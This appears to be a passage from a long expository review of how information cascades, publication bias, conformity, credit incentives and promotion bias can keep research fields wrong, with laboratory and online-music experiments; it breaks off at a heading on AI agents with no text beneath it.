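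Huang (2022), in *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World*, proved that people who keep falling into cascades change course more often in the long run than the truth does. If tests are right 80 per cent of the time and the truth changes every hundred choices on average, behaviour switches after fewer than 61 choices on average. Each cascade has a maximum length, and once it ends, one contrary result is enough to make somebody switch.

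How far this applies to research depends on what researchers are choosing. A drug's effect on blood pressure does not change from year to year, so a cascade on that question need not become outdated. But the best available method or the most useful topic can change quickly, so cascades on methods and topics should shift often. A field that has kept the same method for thirty years while the alternatives changed contradicts these models' predictions.

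### Rare but decisive evidence

Every test described so far gives what economists call a *bounded* private signal, meaning there is a limit to how close to certainty any single result could bring a person on its own. A signal with no such limit is *unbounded*. Smith and Sørensen proved that a herd can settle permanently on the wrong choice only if signals are bounded.

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate a *limit cascade* with a test that gives an idea a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the idea is unsound, all scores are equally likely. If it is sound, high scores are somewhat more common, with density $\tfrac12+s$. The test is bounded, because the best possible score multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 1.5 and the worst halves them. In a limit cascade, which looks the same to an observer as a real cascade, nobody completely ignores their own score, but the chance that the next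 person dissents shrinks so quickly that a wrong herd can still last for ever.

Suppose the densities are instead $2s$ for a sound idea and $2-2s$ for an unsound one. A score very close to 1 is then almost conclusive evidence that the idea is sound, and a score very close to 0 is almost conclusive evidence that it is unsound. Because there is no limit to how strong the evidence from a single score can be, the test is called unbounded. Someone eventually gets a score extreme enough to justify going against the crowd, however large it is, and the field ends up right.

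"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a result by Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) on how long a field should expect to wait for its first correct choice. If the idea is sound, the expected wait is finite only when

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dq}{1-F(q)}$$

is finite, where $F(q)$ is the chance that one researcher's own test leaves her believing in the idea with probability $q$ or less. For the test with densities $2s$ and $2-2s$, $F(q)=q^2$ and the integral is infinite. Somebody is certain to choose correctly in the end, but the average wait has no upper limit. Each person who makes the wrong choice strengthens the case for it a little, so the next person needs a slightly more extreme score to dissent.

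As a rougher example, suppose an unsound idea has attracted a crowd, and only one researcher in a thousand finds its fatal flaw. On average a thousand people will join before that happens, which takes twenty years if fifty enter the field each year. By then the thousand who found no flaw have raised the public belief that the idea is sound from 63 to 82 per cent.

So the theorem is less useful to a historian than it seems. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that no data could distinguish a field in which decisive evidence is extremely rare from one in which it does not exist. They also credit Gale (1996) with observing that very slow learning may look just like learning that has stopped.

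### Choices that reveal more than yes or no

Researchers who publish an exact estimate instead of a verdict reveal what they found. Ali (2018) calls choices *responsive* when any change in a person's belief, however small, changes what they do. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, Ali showed that responsive choices eventually lead people to the truth, whatever kind of tests they have. Choices from a finite list of options can't be responsive, because at least one option is best for a whole range of beliefs. Lee (1993) showed that wrong cascades can arise when people choose from such a list.

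The amount of money or time a funder gives an idea can reflect how promising the funder thinks it is, but that amount cannot fall below zero. A funder who thinks an idea has a 5 per cent chance and one who thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance may both give nothing, and an observer cannot tell their views apart. An idea could therefore stay neglected in a cascade of rejection even in a field where support for popular ideas responds to small changes in the evidence.

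Learning can be very slow even when people can adjust their actions by any amount and no cascade forms. In models by Vives that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, this can happen when people see only a noisy average of what others have done.

Smith and Sørensen showed that when people have different preferences, learning can also stop while they go on disagreeing. For example, some researchers may want to build on an idea if it is sound, while others want to enter the field only if it is unsound, to refute it. If observers cannot tell which kind a researcher is, the public belief can reach a point where a newcomer is just as likely to enter whether the idea is sound or not. From then on, nobody learns from who enters, and within each kind some researchers keep entering while others keep staying out. A long-running split in a field therefore does not prove that people are still learning from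 each other's choices.

### Seeing how things turn out

Diners find out whether the food is good, and if they tell others, a bad restaurant should empty. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) describe a New Mexico village where 84 growers were offered a hybrid seed corn that yielded three times as much as the old one. None had adopted it in 1945, 60 per cent had by 1947, and two years later only 3 per cent still used it because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that corrected itself. But the growers ate the corn, so they could equally have simply learned from experience.

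Seeing outcomes can correct a group's mistakes only about options that somebody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) with two projects, the first paying either 1 or −1 and the second either 2 or −2. Once anyone has tried a project, everyone knows what it pays. But if the first turns out to pay 1 and the second looks unpromising, nobody ever tries the second, and the group stays with the first even if the second would have paid 2. Researchers likewise see how funded programmes turn out but have to guess how unfunded ones would have done.

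It also matters whether people can tell what produced an outcome. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who see how others fared but not what those others did. One example is a pharmaceutical executive who can see how well a rival's drug works but not the research strategy behind it.

Suppose one of two methods is right for a problem, and observers initially consider each equally likely to be the right one. Each laboratory privately picks the right method 80 per cent of the time. Laboratories succeed 70 per cent of the time with the right method and 30 per cent with the wrong one, so 62 per cent succeed overall, whichever method is right. A success suggests that the laboratory chose the right method, but observers don't know which method it chose, so their odds stay even.

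Danenberg and Wolitzky proved that in settings like this, learning generally succeeds when private evidence is very noisy and can fail when it is precise. People with poor private evidence all rely on the public record, so outsiders can guess what they did and learn from the result. It is harder to guess what people with good private evidence did, though those whose evidence is good enough hardly need to learn from others. Most researchers describe their methods in their papers, so this problem should be worst in commercial research and wherever failed attempts go unreported.

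### Researchers publish their reasons

One objection to applying cascade models to research is that scientists, unlike diners choosing a restaurant, publish their data and arguments. If every scientist read all of them, no cascade could block learning.

Sharing only some of the evidence makes wrong cascades rarer but does not rule them out. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that hearing one predecessor's evidence has much the same effect as having a somewhat better test of one's own. They add that people often leave out some of their reasons, especially those they took from someone else.

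When checking takes time or money, a field can end up relying on a single test. Suppose the public belief in an idea is $b$, at least one half, and a researcher could run a check that is right with probability $a$. If $a$ is no greater than $b$, the check can never give her good reason to change her choice. If $a$ is greater, the check raises her chance of being right by $a-b$. When the first researcher's choice has put the public belief at 60 per cent, the second gains nothing from another test that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the test takes any time or money, she skips it, and so does everyone after her. Bikhchandani and colleagues derive this from a version of the binary model in which people have to pay for their signals. They also consider letting people pay a small fee to hear a predecessor's full reasoning, including whatever that person had learned from others. Wrong cascades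 still occur, because at some point the explanation is no longer worth the fee.

People also misread conclusions they do not check. If all readers misread the first researcher's conclusion in the same way 5 per cent of the time, they will be right 59 per cent of the time. Each would have done slightly better by running the test alone, but the gain would have been too small to justify running it.

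This explains why the typical reader accepts a published claim after looking at little more than the abstract and the names of the people who cite it, but it explains less well why *nobody* checks. A thorough replication that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise a researcher's chance of being right from 63 to 90 per cent, and some people will find that worth the trouble. Because they ignore the benefit to everyone else, there will be fewer checks than would be best for the field. But one check is often enough, since others don't have to repeat the work once a refutation is published, and it takes very little contrary evidence to break a cascade. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that scientists are as blind as diners, but it fails where a check takes years of work or brings no credit, or where hardly anyone reads the refutation.

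### Which fields the model fits

A wrong cascade can start and last in a field only when several unfavorable conditions hold together. It must be easier to see who has adopted an idea than why, and the choice must be too coarse to reveal the adopters' doubts. Checking the idea must take more effort than it is worth to an individual. There must also be almost no one in a position to come across decisive evidence by chance.

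Above all, a cascade depends on feedback from outcomes being slow, ambiguous or missing. An engineer will find out if a bridge design is wrong, but a doctor may not find out that a treatment does nothing if most patients recover anyway. Someone who recommends preparing for an event forty years away will get no feedback from the event itself for most of a career. If the preparations go ahead and the event never comes, it may be impossible to tell whether they worked or were never needed.

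If researchers in a field have read and understood several clear results against an idea that appeared at once, and have not changed their views, then something other than an information cascade is sustaining the idea.

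## Why a research field can stay wrong for longer than a cascade would

Cascades are fragile and last only until contrary evidence appears. Most active fields produce several contrary results in twenty years, yet some weak ideas last for decades. Explaining these cases requires an account of *lock-in*, the continued dominance of an idea even though better evidence or a better alternative is available.

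A contrary result can dislodge an idea only if somebody does the research and publishes it, and readers give it its proper weight. The people it persuades must then be willing to act on it and able to stay in the field. Economists and philosophers have modelled what happens when each of these steps fails.

### Readers who count every adopter

Suppose ten researchers in a row have adopted an idea, and each had a private test that is right 60 per cent of the time. A careful observer learns only from the first two adoptions and gives the idea a 63 per cent chance of being right. A naive observer assumes that every adopter got a good result. Ten good results multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so he gives the idea a 98 per cent chance.

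In 2010, Eyster and Rabin modelled people who reason in this way. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), a paper about promotions in science, cites their work for the point that cascades of false belief may be even more likely when people are slightly naive than when everyone is perfectly rational.

After two public contrary results, the careful observer is 43 per cent confident that the idea is sound, while the naive observer is still 96 per cent confident. The naive observer would need to see nine such results before a contrary result from his own test brought him to even odds, and eleven before he thought the idea was probably unsound without testing it himself.

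A researcher who counts each new adopter of an idea as one more good result needs more contrary evidence to reject it as the number of adopters grows. With fifty adopters, he would need fifty-one contrary results. If the whole field reasons this way, and more than one person adopts the idea for every contrary result published, confidence in the idea keeps rising while the evidence against it accumulates.

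In the binary model, naivety does not change which idea wins, but it makes people almost certain that the winning idea is right, so the cascade is no longer fragile.

The weak point of this explanation is that it requires people never to ask why the others joined. Someone who learns that forty-eight of the fifty adopters were following the first two should return to 63 per cent confidence in the idea, even without new evidence about it. A reader who traces a long list of citations back to two small experiments is in much the same position.

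### Failures that stay in the drawer

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public evidence eventually corrects a wrong cascade, provided that results are published regardless of outcome. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled a field where this condition fails and researchers repeatedly test a single claim. All positive results are published, but only some negative ones are. Readers update their beliefs correctly except that they don't account for the unpublished results. Once they are confident enough in the claim, the field treats it as a fact and stops testing it.

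Suppose a claim is false, and researchers test it with a method that wrongly supports false claims 5 per cent of the time and misses true ones 40 per cent of the time. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and each negative result divides them by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Of a hundred tests, about five will be positive and ninety-five negative. If all hundred are published, readers will reject the claim. If all the positive results but only one in ten of the negative ones are published, readers will see five positive papers and nine or ten negative ones, and those who started at even odds will end at about 67 to 1 in favour of the claim.

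So each additional paper, on average, makes readers more confident of something false. Stricter standards of proof don't reliably help, because waiting for more papers also gives this false confidence more time to grow. With the error rates above and a strict standard, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim is likely to become an accepted fact unless a negative result is at least 20 per cent as likely as a positive one to be published. Actual rates can be lower. They cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of the 38 positive studies were published as positive but only 3 of the 24 negative ones were published as negative.

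Careless or opportunistic analysis can produce more false positives than readers expect. If the real rate is 25 per cent and readers assume it is 5, even a field that publishes every result can accept false claims.

The model assumes that journals treat negative results the same way throughout, which may be too pessimistic. A failure to confirm something everybody believes is surprising, and surprising papers are easier to publish. Early papers on the idea that symmetrical animals mate more successfully all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common once the idea was established. When Nissen and colleagues let negative results become easier to publish as belief grew, false claims were accepted as facts much less often. They also restrict their conclusions to modest facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. A false claim that many other results depend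 on will eventually contradict some of them.

### Work that nobody does

Contrary evidence may also be missing because nobody is doing the work that would produce it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen even among scientists who share all their data honestly. In his models, adapted from the economists Bala and Goyal, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better to her and passes her results to her neighbours in a network. If they all choose the same method, they learn nothing more about the other one.

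Suppose an old method works 50 per cent of the time and a new one 55 per cent. If ten scientists try the new method five times each and pool the results, they will still see fewer than 25 successes in about a fifth of cases. If everyone sees all the data, the whole field may drop the new method at once after a bad run like this, and then no one will collect more data on it. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, some will probably miss the bad run and continue long enough to find out that the new method is better. Limited communication can therefore make a field more reliable, though slower to agree.

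Later tests made this result look less general. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that sparse networks help mainly when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the samples are small and the methods differ little. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations with almost no conformity, a fully connected group of ten reached the correct consensus less often than the other networks, but the differences were fairly small. They also warn, citing Rosenstock and colleagues and work by Frey and Šešelja, that minor changes to such models sometimes alter the results greatly. So rapid communication can end exploration too early, but these models don't justify a general policy of limiting communication among scientists.

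Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, also found an advantage in ignorance, though the scientists in his model never misjudge a project. They all know the value of every finished project, and each picks the next project with the highest expected value. In his simplest example, the first project in a new field is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0. Every later project is worth one more or one less than the project before it. If the last project in an existing field was worth 1, the next is also worth 1 on average, so nobody has a reason to start a new field. A new field that succeeds would open up a series of projects for other people, while one that fails wastes only one project, but the scientist who would have to take the risk ignores the benefit to others.

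His historical example is particle physics. By the late 1960s much of the profession had rejected quantum field theory in favour of the "bootstrap model", a fashion centred on the American west coast. A group of physicists far away in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model.

Mandler distinguishes his herds from those of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani and colleagues because nobody in his model copies people who know more. His scientists also abandon a field as soon as its projects turn out badly, so the model can explain why researchers neglect a better approach but not why they stick with one that keeps failing.

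Researchers who stay close to work they already know can leave many important approaches unexplored. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, simulated research as a search across a landscape with two hills rising from low ground. Each point is an approach to a topic, and its height is the scientific importance of what the approach reveals. "Followers" look at neighbouring approaches that others have tried and move towards the best, while "mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried. A community of 400 mavericks explored 90 per cent of the approaches that had any importance. The same number of followers explored 17 per cent, even with five times as long, because most of them got stuck in clusters on low ground.

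Weisberg then tested ways to stop followers from herding. In a community of 200 followers who could see somewhat further, making 2 per cent of moves risky jumps raised the share of important approaches explored from 10 to 20 per cent. Making the jumps five times as frequent raised it only to about 24 per cent. When 150 followers could see an eighth of the landscape, the share reached 40 per cent, but a moderate increase in what they could see made them do worse because it mostly showed them more low ground.

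The size of these effects probably depends a lot on the rules of the simulation. A follower stops permanently once all the neighboring approaches have been tried and none is better than her own. A real researcher in that position would be more likely to change topic.

### Credit and the choice of field

Competition for credit ought to discourage scientists from crowding into the same programme. Under the *priority rule*, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit. If ten equally able people work on a popular programme with a 60 per cent chance of success, each has a 6 per cent chance of getting the credit. A newcomer would do better working alone on a neglected programme with a 10 per cent chance. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that the rule produces close to the best distribution of scientists across programmes.

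In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens uses "herding" in a narrower sense than most economists, to mean that a programme has far more researchers than would be best. A shared bias can cause this. Suppose two programmes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, but everyone believes that the first has a 60 per cent chance. If researchers spread out until the expected credit looks equal, two thirds of them will join the first programme, when half would be best. Crowding limits the effect of the bias, since everyone would otherwise join the first programme, but Strevens notes that crowding cannot remove the surplus entirely.

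The priority rule rewards a researcher for leaving the crowd only if the field can eventually tell who was right. Banerjee's prize for originality had the same requirement. If no result ever settles the question, a researcher gets credit mainly for work that her colleagues find promising, which gives her a reason to stay with the crowd.

Baccara, Levy and Razin (2024), in *Research Waves*, modelled careers in which each researcher decides when to enter one of two fields and can never switch. From then on, her rewards depend on how promising her field looks to the profession. The more people work in a field, the faster news about it arrives.

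The outcome depends on what kinds of discoveries are possible. Suppose that researchers can only discover fatal flaws, that field A starts with a 55 per cent chance of being viable and field B with 50 per cent, and that those working in A would find a flaw, if there is one, after two years on average. After five years without one, the probability that A is viable has risen to 94 per cent, while B remains at 50 per cent because nobody has worked on it. Newcomers therefore keep joining A, and nobody explores B unless a flaw in A turns up early enough. Baccara and colleagues found that this herding is hard to stop. Tenure deadlines and rewards for early entry speed it up, and research grants can redirect it to B but cannot split researchers between the two fields.

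If the only possible news about a field is a breakthrough, a lack of news is evidence against the field. Researchers rush into field A, grow disappointed, and in some cases a second wave enters field B. The second wave is never larger than the first.

Confidence in A is justified in the first case, because people looked for a flaw and did not find one. An observer who sees a crowded field with rising confidence should therefore ask whether its members would have noticed a flaw. The model explains persistent error less well, because the first flaw to appear is conclusive and everyone accepts it. But researchers who have already joined A cannot leave, and outside the model they go on to review papers and judge job candidates.

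### Going along with colleagues

Even researchers whom the evidence has persuaded may not act on it. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, studied scientists who choose between two theories partly on scientific merit and partly from a wish to agree with their colleagues. Let $m$ be the average choice, running from −1 if everybody holds the old theory to 1 if everybody holds the new one. In a large community it settles where

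$$m = \tanh(e + c\,m),$$

where $e$ is the strength of the evidence for the new theory, $c$ is the strength of the wish to agree, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. The more the scientists differ in their personal judgements, the smaller both $e$ and $c$ become.

If $c$ is less than 1, the share of scientists choosing the new theory can settle at only one level. If $c$ is above 1, there may be two. Suppose $e = 0.1$, which would lead 55 per cent of scientists to choose the new theory if they ignored each other. With $c = 1.5$, the share settles at 95 per cent if it starts above about 40 per cent, and at 10 per cent if it starts below that. Two communities with the same evidence and standards can therefore favour different theories indefinitely.

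Better evidence has little visible effect at first. As $e$ rises from 0.1 to 0.21, support for the new theory in the community that favours the old one rises only from 10 to about 21 per cent. With slightly more evidence, the old consensus collapses and support for the new theory jumps to about 96 per cent. Evidence of that strength would have persuaded only 60 per cent of scientists if they had ignored each other. Brock and Durlauf conclude that social pressure can speed up a better theory's acceptance as well as delay it.

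The scientists in Brock and Durlauf's model, however, do not produce evidence. The strength of the evidence is set outside the model and does not depend on which theory the scientists choose. The model also leaves out funding and the ability to publish, though Brock and Durlauf suspect that adding them would not change the general picture.

In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, scientists have to gather the evidence themselves, so conformity does further damage by stopping them from testing the better option. They simulated groups of ten scientists who chose between methods that worked 50 and 55 per cent of the time. With almost no conformity, groups ended up using the better method in 96 per cent of runs. When the wish to conform was fairly strong ($k = 0.1$ in their formula), groups did so in 55 per cent of runs, little better than chance. With five methods and a stronger wish to conform,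 groups found the best one in 19 per cent of runs, about what random choice would give, compared with more than 88 per cent without conformity.

More data won't necessarily help, because a tightly knit group can keep using the worse method even as evidence from outside makes its members more certain that the other is better. Weatherall and O'Connor found that such groups can switch to the better method if members occasionally act on their own beliefs regardless of what the others do. Conformity also matters less when one method is much better than the other. The model is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows the value of $k$ for a real field, and the results depend heavily on it. Weatherall and O'Connor claim to show only how conformity could produce these patterns.

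### Choosing one's successors

Akerlof and Michaillat offer an explanation in which nobody changes their mind. They took the idea from experiments at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s, where two species of flour beetle shared a jar of flour. One species always died out, but not always the less fit one. The beetles eat eggs and prefer those of the other species, so whichever species gained an early lead tended to increase it.

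In the model, tenured scientists believe in either an old paradigm or a new and better one. They train students, who adopt their supervisor's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Work based on the better paradigm is better on average, so if the judges were unbiased, its followers would get tenure more often, and $J$ is the difference between the two success rates in that case. But the judges are biased. They raise the chances of candidates from their own side by $\varepsilon$ and lower those of the others by the same amount.

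Without bias, the better paradigm always wins eventually. With bias greater than $J/2$, it wins only if its share of tenured scientists starts above

$$\sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{J}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

Suppose unbiased judges would give tenure to 60 per cent of the new paradigm's candidates and 50 per cent of the old one's, so $J$ is 0.1, and let the bias also be 0.1. The threshold is then 25 per cent of tenured posts. If the new paradigm holds only 20 per cent, most of its candidates face a judge from the old paradigm, and 54 per cent of them get tenure, compared with 56 per cent of their rivals. The new paradigm's share therefore shrinks towards zero, although its work is better and both sides are equally biased.

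Fields with weak tests are most at risk because the quality of a candidate's work reveals little about whether her paradigm is right. Akerlof and Michaillat use the statistical term *power* for the chance that an unbiased judge would turn down a follower of the worse paradigm. If that chance rose from 50 to 80 per cent in the example, $J$ would be 0.4 and the new paradigm would win from any starting point. A sudden improvement in the tests can also start a revolution. If the new paradigm holds 5 per cent of the posts, it begins to grow only once $J$ rises above 0.18.

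Weak tests slow progress even when nobody is biased. If each tenured scientist puts forward one candidate every ten years, a better paradigm that starts with 5 per cent of the posts takes about 290 years to reach half of them when $J$ is 0.1, and about 74 years when $J$ is 0.4.

One of their cases is that of Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in the 1880s that an economy could have more productive capacity than buyers were able and willing to pay for. A Harvard professor called the notion absurd, and Crocker complained in 1895 that no professional economist had ever publicly accepted his arguments. Economists stopped dismissing such views only after the Great Depression had severely tested the old theory and Keynes had published his *General Theory*. The case fits the model, but it also fits several others. Crocker was an outsider, and economists may simply have found his arguments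 poor.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody ever switches sides. Akerlof and Michaillat also worked out a version in which some students do, and in that version neither paradigm dies out completely. In the example with $J$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.1, the better paradigm ends up with a majority, whatever its initial share, if two students in a hundred choose the paradigm their supervisor rejects. But with one candidate per scientist every ten years, the climb from a small minority would take centuries, so a historian could hardly distinguish it from permanent lock-in.

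A worse paradigm can also win without any favouritism if its followers train more students. In the same example, training a little over 20 per cent more is enough. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built an evolutionary model of a similar process, in which laboratories that publish more have more "progeny", which inherit their methods. Careful work takes longer, so careful laboratories publish less. O'Connor (2019) applied the same reasoning to risky research. Cautious scientists can teach their students a reliable routine, but scientists who succeed with a risky project cannot easily pass on their luck, so cautious work may spread even if nobody prefers it. She presents this as a possible mechanism, not as a measurement of what has happened.

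Training can also hold a paradigm in place. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) points out that researchers spend years mastering their field's methods and would lose much of that investment by changing. He suggests, for example, that turbulence may be so hard to understand partly because physicists describe fluids with continuous equations. But a field is locked in only if a better alternative was available, and for many of his cases this is conjecture.

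### Telling these explanations apart from a cascade

Several of these causes can operate at once, and a cascade may have started the whole process. They still leave different traces.

| What keeps the idea in place | What a pure cascade would look like | What would point to this cause instead |
|---|---|---|
| Naive counting of adopters | Confidence stays modest however large the crowd becomes | Confidence grows with the crowd, and falls when people learn that most adopters copied |
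| Unpublished failures | Further published tests tend to correct the field | Registers and private files contain many failures, while confidence grows with every new paper |
| Exploration that ended early | Many people have private results that conflict with their choice | Everyone knows the same data and draws the same conclusion, but nobody has tried the alternative since |
| Credit and career rewards | People change topic when their beliefs change | People change topic when grants or prizes change, while their beliefs stay the same |
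| Conformity | People think, on balance, that what they do is right | Anonymous answers favour the alternative, but practice does not change |
| Favouritism in promotion | Senior and junior researchers change course soon after a strong public result | Few individuals change their minds, and the field shifts only as people retire and others replace them |

A historian can look for the last of these patterns in dated publications and appointments, but a slow change of generations does not by itself prove favouritism, because older researchers may just be harder to persuade. The direct test would compare equally good candidates from rival schools to see whether their success depends on who judges them. Akerlof and Michaillat advise caution here, because the comparisons require a measure of quality that does not come from the same judges.

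## Laboratory experiments on people and on AI agents

A historian seldom knows what researchers privately believed when they took up an idea. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and hands out the private signals, so she can tell whether each person went against what they saw. Economists have run such experiments since the 1990s to test whether people behave as the cascade model predicts.

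### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the binary model into a guessing game for students. Urn A held two light balls and one dark, and urn B held one light and two dark. At the start of each round, the experimenters threw a die to pick an urn and kept the result secret. Six students then took turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing to everyone which urn they thought it came from. Students earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

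A light ball doubles the odds in favour of urn A, and a dark one halves them. Suppose students go by their own ball when the evidence is tied. If the first two students guess A, both must have drawn light balls, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of urn A. A third student who draws a dark ball still has odds of 2 to 1 in favour of urn A, so she should guess A, and a cascade begins as in the binary model.

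In 56 rounds, the early guesses gave later students good reason to ignore the ball they had drawn, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn. This can happen even when everyone reasons well, because two matching draws point to the wrong urn one time in five.

The conditions were nearly ideal for a cascade. Every student knew how reliable their own ball was as evidence and that the other students' balls were just as reliable, and nobody could explain their guess.

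### How much people trust other people's choices

Many similar experiments followed, and Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them, with about 30,000 decisions by some 2,800 people. This was enough data to estimate how often going against one's own signal was right in each situation. A player who wants to win should go against her signal whenever it is more likely than not to be wrong, but the average player did so only once the odds against it had passed 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players made the wrong choice more often than not. In an earlier version of the study, Weizsäcker (2008) put their earnings in those situations at 53 per cent of the possible payoffs, hardly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin.

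Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment under the same title, found the same bias, but weaker. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that came up, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. After an unlucky run of draws, his method could count a player who sensibly trusted a good signal as mistaken.

With the true figures and nearly the same data, the average player went against her own signal once the chance that it was wrong passed 61 per cent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 44 per cent Weizsäcker had found. They also earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have earned. Weizsäcker's 53 per cent isn't directly comparable, because it seems to be a share of the full prize, since a coin-tosser scores about 50 on his scale.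 In one large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that the bias nearly disappeared.

In *The Wisdom Of Others*, a short post on Weizsäcker's results, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people may underrate others because copying makes a person look unsure of her own evidence and abilities. This is the opposite of reputational herding, where people copy to look able. Players in a laboratory have little reputation at stake, so if Hanson is right, their reluctance to copy would have to be a habit they bring with them.

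Even a little stubbornness delays a cascade. Suppose tests are right 60 per cent of the time and everyone is known to demand odds of 1.6 to 1 before overruling their own result. When adoptions lead by two, the public odds are 2.25 to 1, and a bad result lowers them to 1.5 to 1. The researcher therefore rejects the idea, and the others can infer her result from her choice. A cascade now needs a lead of three rather than two, and it is right 77 per cent of the time instead of 69. Demanding 2 to 1 gives the same result. The urn games therefore lend little support to the complaint that people copy each other too readily, and the bias they do reveal, towards one's own evidence, would help a field.

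Long runs of identical choices seem to sway people more than they should. In a 2010 experiment, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler, Bracht and Winter let well-informed players watch a cascade among poorly informed ones. The followers in a cascade add no evidence, so a well-informed player whose signal contradicted the cascade should always have gone against it. Players did so only about a third of the time, and less often the longer the run had lasted.

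*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which players guessed four at a time. Everyone in the second group had seen the first group's guesses, so their own guesses partly repeated them. A careful player in the third group would have allowed for this repetition, which can mean going against the guesses she has just seen. Players rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else's guesses.

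This is what naive counting predicts. People apparently give too little weight to one or two independent choices and too much to a long run of copied ones. The second error is probably more serious for a research field, because it can keep a wrong cascade going after a good contrary result appears.

### When imitation helps

All these experiments hid people's evidence from one another. Agranov and colleagues studied what imitation does when the evidence is public. Their subjects guessed the majority colour of an urn with six balls of one colour and four of the other. They guessed twenty times, and each person received a new draw after every guess. In some groups of eight, everyone could see all the draws, and in others they could also see everyone's earlier guesses.

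People who saw others' guesses were right about 5 per cent more often, and their groups agreed more. This was despite the guesses being redundant, since anyone could count the balls, and potentially harmful, since they could tempt people to follow the crowd. People mostly used the guesses when the count was close, and then chose the better-supported colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw only the draws. When one colour was well ahead, they almost ignored the guesses.

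The likely explanation is that people sometimes misread evidence, and others' conclusions help correct their mistakes. A scientist who reads an ambiguous data set and then checks how her colleagues interpreted it is doing something similar. She would look like a follower to an outside observer, but her field might be learning faster because of people like her.

The result is less secure for two reasons. First, everyone who saw only the draws took part online, while half the sessions with visible guesses took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues compared the online and laboratory sessions with visible guesses and found no difference. Second, they cite a similar experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020), in which people worked in pairs and seeing a partner's guesses made no significant difference, though a single partner may be too few to help.

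Agranov and colleagues also ran groups in which people saw each other's guesses but only their own draws. These people did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When the draws were public, the larger groups did better. Seeing only guesses would limit perfect reasoners too. In simulations of the last round, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone, 90 per cent in groups of eight that saw only guesses, and over 99 per cent in groups that saw all the draws. Doubling the size of a field may therefore add very little if its members learn only what the others have concluded.

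### The music market

Researchers choosing a topic face dozens of options of uncertain value. In that respect they are more like people browsing for music than participants in an urn experiment, who choose between two answers, one of which is right. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, chose songs to play, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it.

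The website put some visitors in an independent group that saw only the names of songs and bands. It sent the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The songs appeared in a random grid in one experiment, while in another the worlds listed them by popularity.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, although the songs and the kinds of people were the same. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible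 for the rest.

The separate worlds make this experiment valuable to anyone studying research. A field has only one history, and afterwards its leading idea will look as if it was always going to win. Salganik and colleagues could compare eight histories of the same songs to see how much of a song's success came from the song itself.

False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran another online music market, with 12,207 participants, and showed some of them the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became self-fulfilling, but the very best ones recovered in the long run.

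None of this proves there was a cascade. In a cascade people ignore their private signals, but these visitors heard a song before deciding whether to download it. A high download count may just have persuaded more of them to listen to a song, which they then judged for themselves. Some may have wanted to know the songs that other people knew. Nobody asked them what they would have thought of a song without the count, and no song was the correct choice. Salganik and colleagues call the result "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" an information cascade.

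Çelen and Kariv's experiment could distinguish a cascade from a weaker tendency to follow the crowd. Each subject's signal was a number, and before seeing it she had to state how high it would need to be for her to choose one option over the other. A subject who set this threshold so low that any number would pass was in a cascade, while one who set it merely low was leaning towards the crowd but might still have left it. The website recorded nothing comparable, so its results fit cumulative advantage at least as well as a cascade.

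### AI agents in the music market

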